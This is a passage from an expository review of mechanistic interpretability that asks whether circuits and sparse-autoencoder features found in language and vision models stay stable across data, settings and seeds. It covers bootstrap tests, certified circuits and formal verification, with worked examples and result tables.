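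These figures assume that the researcher decided in advance where to intervene and how the unit encodes its value. If the researcher instead trains a flexible map until the interventions succeed, a false hypothesis may pass almost every time. Success is then weak evidence for the same reason stability is weak evidence when developers have tuned a method to be stable. An intervention can support a claim about the model's reasoning only with further assumptions about how the model encodes information, what should replace the original value, and whether the altered model still works as usual.

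Researchers can test some of these assumptions with more interventions, such as freezing a suspected backup, deleting the dimensions identified by a map, or trying a kind of input that wasn't used to fit the map.

Stability still matters when researchers test an explanation by intervening on the model. Lee and colleagues point out that the same internal intervention often has different effects on similar inputs, and resampling studies of circuits also find large variation. A patch that turns "Rome" into "Paris" in one sentence is good evidence about that sentence, but a claim about how the model recalls landmarks in general requires testing how often the patch works in other sentences.

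## Whether circuits survive a change of data or settings

A circuit for recalling landmarks is also meant to explain what the model does across many sentences. Researchers find the circuit by studying a sample of those sentences, and they may find a different one if they change the sample or the way they score connections between the network's parts.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues argue that finding a circuit is like estimating an average from a survey. The researcher pairs each sentence with a corrupted version, such as one with a different name. For each pair, a connection's score is how much the output changes when that connection alone carries its value from the corrupted sentence. The researcher averages each connection's scores over all the pairs and keeps the connections with the highest averages.

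The last step can turn a tiny difference in scores into a different circuit. Suppose the circuit has room for only one of two connections. Their true average effects are 1.00 and 0.98, and both effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 across sentences. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will score higher 39 per cent of the time with 100 sentences and 0.2 per cent with 10,000.

When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in the language model GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was roughly half the average. Computing exact scores for all 32,491 of the model's connections on 1,000 sentences takes about 65 million runs, so most researchers estimate the scores from gradients, using a family of methods called edge attribution patching (EAP). With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

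To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one circuit contains connections 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another contains 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of the six connections, so the index is 0.33. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common.

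### Changing the data

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. They used three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a verb that fits a singular or plural subject, and completing a date range with a later year. They found the circuits with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients.

One of their tests was the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new sample. They picked examples at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before picking the next, until the new dataset was as large as the original. Some examples appear several times in the new dataset, and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. They made 100 datasets this way and searched for a circuit with each one. In another test, they paraphrased the prompts.

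The average overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.561 under the bootstrap and 0.799 under paraphrasing. Circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers, was 0.440 under the bootstrap and 0.150 under paraphrasing. The less stable circuits were therefore also less faithful, as one would expect if stability were a good proxy for truth.

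The two averages don't cover the same tasks, however, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb prompts. The table shows the five combinations of model and task on which they ran both tests.

| Model and task | Bootstrap overlap | Bootstrap error | Paraphrase overlap | Paraphrase error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, years | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Llama Instruct, years | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
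| Llama, names | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Llama Instruct, names | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Higher average overlap still goes with lower average error. Overlap was 0.43 and error 0.38 under the bootstrap, compared with 0.80 and 0.15 under paraphrasing. But nearly all of the fall in error comes from the names task. On the years task, overlap rose by half for one Llama model and more than doubled for the other, while error hardly changed. The two tests also used different datasets, which may have affected both stability and error.

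Comparing tasks instead of tests can reverse the pattern. Under the bootstrap, Llama's circuits for the verb task were more stable than its circuits for the years task, with an overlap of 0.66 compared with 0.42. But the verb circuits usually gave a different answer from the model, with an error of 0.80, while the error for the years circuits was 0.21.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on the verb task met that standard. Every resample gave the same circuit, which had an error of 0.08. The threshold is a reasonable definition of stability, but it would be a poor test of truth. When Méloux and colleagues generated fresh datasets for the verb task, Llama's circuits had an overlap of 0.80 and an error of 0.77.

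### Changing the settings

Researchers also have to choose how to estimate the scores, how to combine them across examples and what to put in place of the connections they remove. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the years task, one combination gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086) but had nearly the same error, 0.19 and 0.20. A third circuit overlapped more with the 28-connection one (0.298) but had an error of 0.41.

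A different circuit is therefore not necessarily worse, but equal errors don't show that both circuits are right. Five of the seven combinations gave an error of 0.20, with circuits of 10 to 23 connections. These connections may contribute little, and the values substituted for the rest of the network may produce most of the answers. Testing a circuit with no connections would help to rule that out.

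*CircuitKIT* (2026) compares several discovery methods on the names task, for which earlier researchers had identified a well-known set of components. One method's circuit was as faithful as the others but contained none of those components.

The choice of circuit isn't arbitrary, though. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small by varying many settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, although just seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise reports that discovered circuits are more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.2746 against 0.4230 for the random ones.

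### Why circuits change

Sampling noise is the simplest reason for a circuit to change, and more data reduces it. In the earlier example, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 almost guaranteed that the stronger connection was selected. However, replacing the weaker connection with the stronger one would barely improve the circuit, because the two have almost the same effect. This may be one reason circuits can differ so much without differing in error.

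Approximation error is harder to remove. More data averages out its random part, but some approximations are wrong in the same direction every time. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identify an error of this kind in EAP-IG in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The method gives the same weight to the gradient at every step between the corrupted input and the original, even if the connection's value changes much more in some steps than in others.

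For example, suppose there are two steps. A connection's value rises by 0.1 in the first step, where the gradient is 4, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. Its real effect on the output is

$$4 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 0.9 = 0.4$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1 by the average gradient of 2, which gives a score of 2. It would therefore rank this connection above one whose real effect of 1 was scored correctly. More data would make that mistake more consistent, so the circuit would become more stable without becoming more accurate.

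Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the connection's value moves in that step. They tested it on four models, using four samples of 1,000 examples drawn from a set of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples as much as EAP-IG's or more, but were about equally faithful.

Some of the variation is real, because a model may use different connections for different inputs. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For GPT-2 small on the verb task, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also finds only moderate overlap between circuits for variants of the same task, with averages from 0.30 to 0.66.

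More data can hide real variation between prompts. Suppose a model uses connection A for half of its prompts and connection B for the other half. A large enough mixed sample will always give a circuit containing both, so the circuit is perfectly stable, but for every prompt it includes a connection that the model doesn't use. This kind of averaging may explain why Méloux and colleagues found high overlap under paraphrasing while Wu and colleagues, who looked at prompts one by one, found almost none between the two groups of templates.

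The last reason is non-identifiability: several explanations fit the model equally well, and no amount of data of the same kind can distinguish them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this in a copying task, where a model sees a sequence such as A B C D and must produce D when A B C appears again. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

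They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different components for the two rules. The tests detected differences in both the circuits and what the circuits did.

That makes their main result fairly convincing for the copying task, but it may not hold for other tasks and methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that its circuits were functionally uncorrelated, so they differed in more than their connections. A low Jaccard index can't show whether two circuits differ in function, because it measures only how much their connections overlap.

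### Features that depend on the seed

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for a network's features. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and describes each of the network's internal states as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction is a feature the network uses. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the directions learned depend heavily on the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights.

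Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired each feature in one with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. For each feature, an autoencoder has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the network's state. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

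Only 42 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When nine autoencoders were trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Training for longer increased the overlap, while adding more features reduced it.

Features found with more seeds generally had better explanations, which partly supports using stability as a proxy. But some features that didn't reappear were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That description predicted the feature's activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but the feature's closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not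 a complete list of the features the network uses.

Different features can also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one autoencoder uses the directions $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, while another uses

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

Each set can describe every point in the space exactly. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and one in the other is 0.67, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard the two sets have no features in common.

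In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and separated the features that nearly always reappeared from those that almost never did. The unstable features differed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of the network's activity each time.

Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstructions and the model's next-word predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. Stability was therefore a fair guide to a feature's importance, but a feature that fails to reappear may still be part of a correct description.

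*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. With 5 million tokens, 2.2 per cent of the features matched, and with 50 million, 28.9 per cent did. Yet the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million.

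They also prove that the features will converge with enough data, but only under further conditions, including that a single set of features is best by the training objective and that training finds it. If the two sets of directions above were equally good by that objective, the autoencoder could learn either one, however much data it had.

### Certified circuits

One response to this variation is to find many circuits and keep the parts that recur. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across different settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does it across different versions of the data and proves that small changes to the data won't overturn the result.

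Suppose someone has 50 photographs of crocodiles and wants to know which parts of an image classifier recognise them. The procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Delete each photograph with probability $p$, independently of the others, and run the discovery method on the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count each run as a vote for the parts in its circuit and against all other parts.
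3. Include a part if its share of the votes is above a threshold $t$, and exclude it if the share against it is above $t$.
4. Abstain on the remaining parts, which also stay out of the final circuit.

An edit to the dataset adds, removes or replaces one photograph. The certificate covers every combination of edits up to a radius of

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

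where the brackets mean rounding down. For $t = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 5 edits.

The formula comes from comparing the original dataset with one that differs by $r$ edits. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove every photograph that the edits affected, and the discovery method then receives the same data either way. A part's share of the votes can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. If it starts above $t$, it keeps a majority as long as

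$$t - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Solving for $r$ gives the radius. In the example, five edits can lower a share of 95 per cent to 54 per cent at worst, while six could lower it to 48 per cent.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit can't change within this radius, but their proof shows only that each part keeps its majority. With $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.95$, the radius is 1. Suppose the discovery method includes a neuron whenever at least one of six particular photographs survives the deletions. This happens 95.3 per cent of the time, so the neuron is in the circuit. If someone removes one of the six photographs, the method includes the neuron only 92.2 per cent of the time, which is still a large majority but below the threshold, so the procedure abstains and the neuron drops out of the circuit.

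Even without this gap, the certificate would cover only stability, like the one for SmoothGrad. If a discovery method returns the same ten neurons for any photographs, those neurons get every vote. With $t = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, they are certified for five edits, even if they have nothing to do with crocodiles. Evidence that a certified circuit is correct has to come from other tests.

Anani and colleagues measured each circuit's accuracy by switching off everything outside it. The table gives their results for the image classifier ResNet-101, averaged over classes such as "African crocodile". ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers. Size is the fraction of candidate parts that the circuit includes, and the table shows each kind of circuit at its most accurate size.

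| Photographs | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's accuracy | Certified circuit's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's size | Certified circuit's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

On three language tasks with GPT-2 small, both kinds of circuit got every answer right, but the certified ones used 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. The gains were smaller for a vision transformer, about two percentage points of accuracy.

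Some of the improvement came from leaving out unstable parts. Anani and colleagues also built circuits from every part that won a simple majority over the same 1,000 runs, and these were less accurate than the certified circuits. For the class "digital watch", the neurons on which the procedure abstained responded mainly to things that appear alongside watches, such as hands and wrists.

This is good evidence that stable parts are useful for recognising the class, but weaker evidence that the circuit describes how the model works. If the classifier relies partly on wrists to recognise watches, a faithful account should include the wrist neurons. On ImageNet-A, the full model was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuit 94 per cent, so they gave different answers for at least 87 per cent of the photographs. A circuit that explained the model's behaviour on those photographs would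 have to reproduce its mistakes.

The test is also lenient, because each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The language results are more convincing in this respect, because the circuits and the full model both got every answer right on the standard prompts.

### Proving that a circuit matches the model

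A certificate can instead compare the circuit with the model directly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a fixed circuit $C$ and prove that its output stays within $\delta$ of the full model's for every input in a region:

$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } \|z - x\| \le \epsilon$$

They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and use verification software to check that the gap between their outputs never exceeds $\delta$. The ten arbitrary neurons would fail this test unless they happened to reproduce the network's outputs.

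Ordinary discovery methods check a circuit only on sampled inputs. On four image datasets, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits found this way stayed within the limit throughout the surrounding region. When Hadad and colleagues ran the verifier at each step of the search, all the circuits stayed within the limit, and they were slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average size rose from 12.6 neurons to 15.8, and the time needed rose from 0.3 seconds to about ten minutes. The experiments used small models because the software can't yet handle large ones.

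This certificate is much closer to a guarantee of truth, but it covers only the circuit's outputs. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example in which a network combines six parts by XOR, and its output always equals its second input, $x_2$. One part computes $x_2$ directly, so it is a perfect circuit by itself. Two other parts compute $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ means XOR, and together they also give

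$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$$

Both circuits match the network on every possible input, and their Jaccard index is 0.
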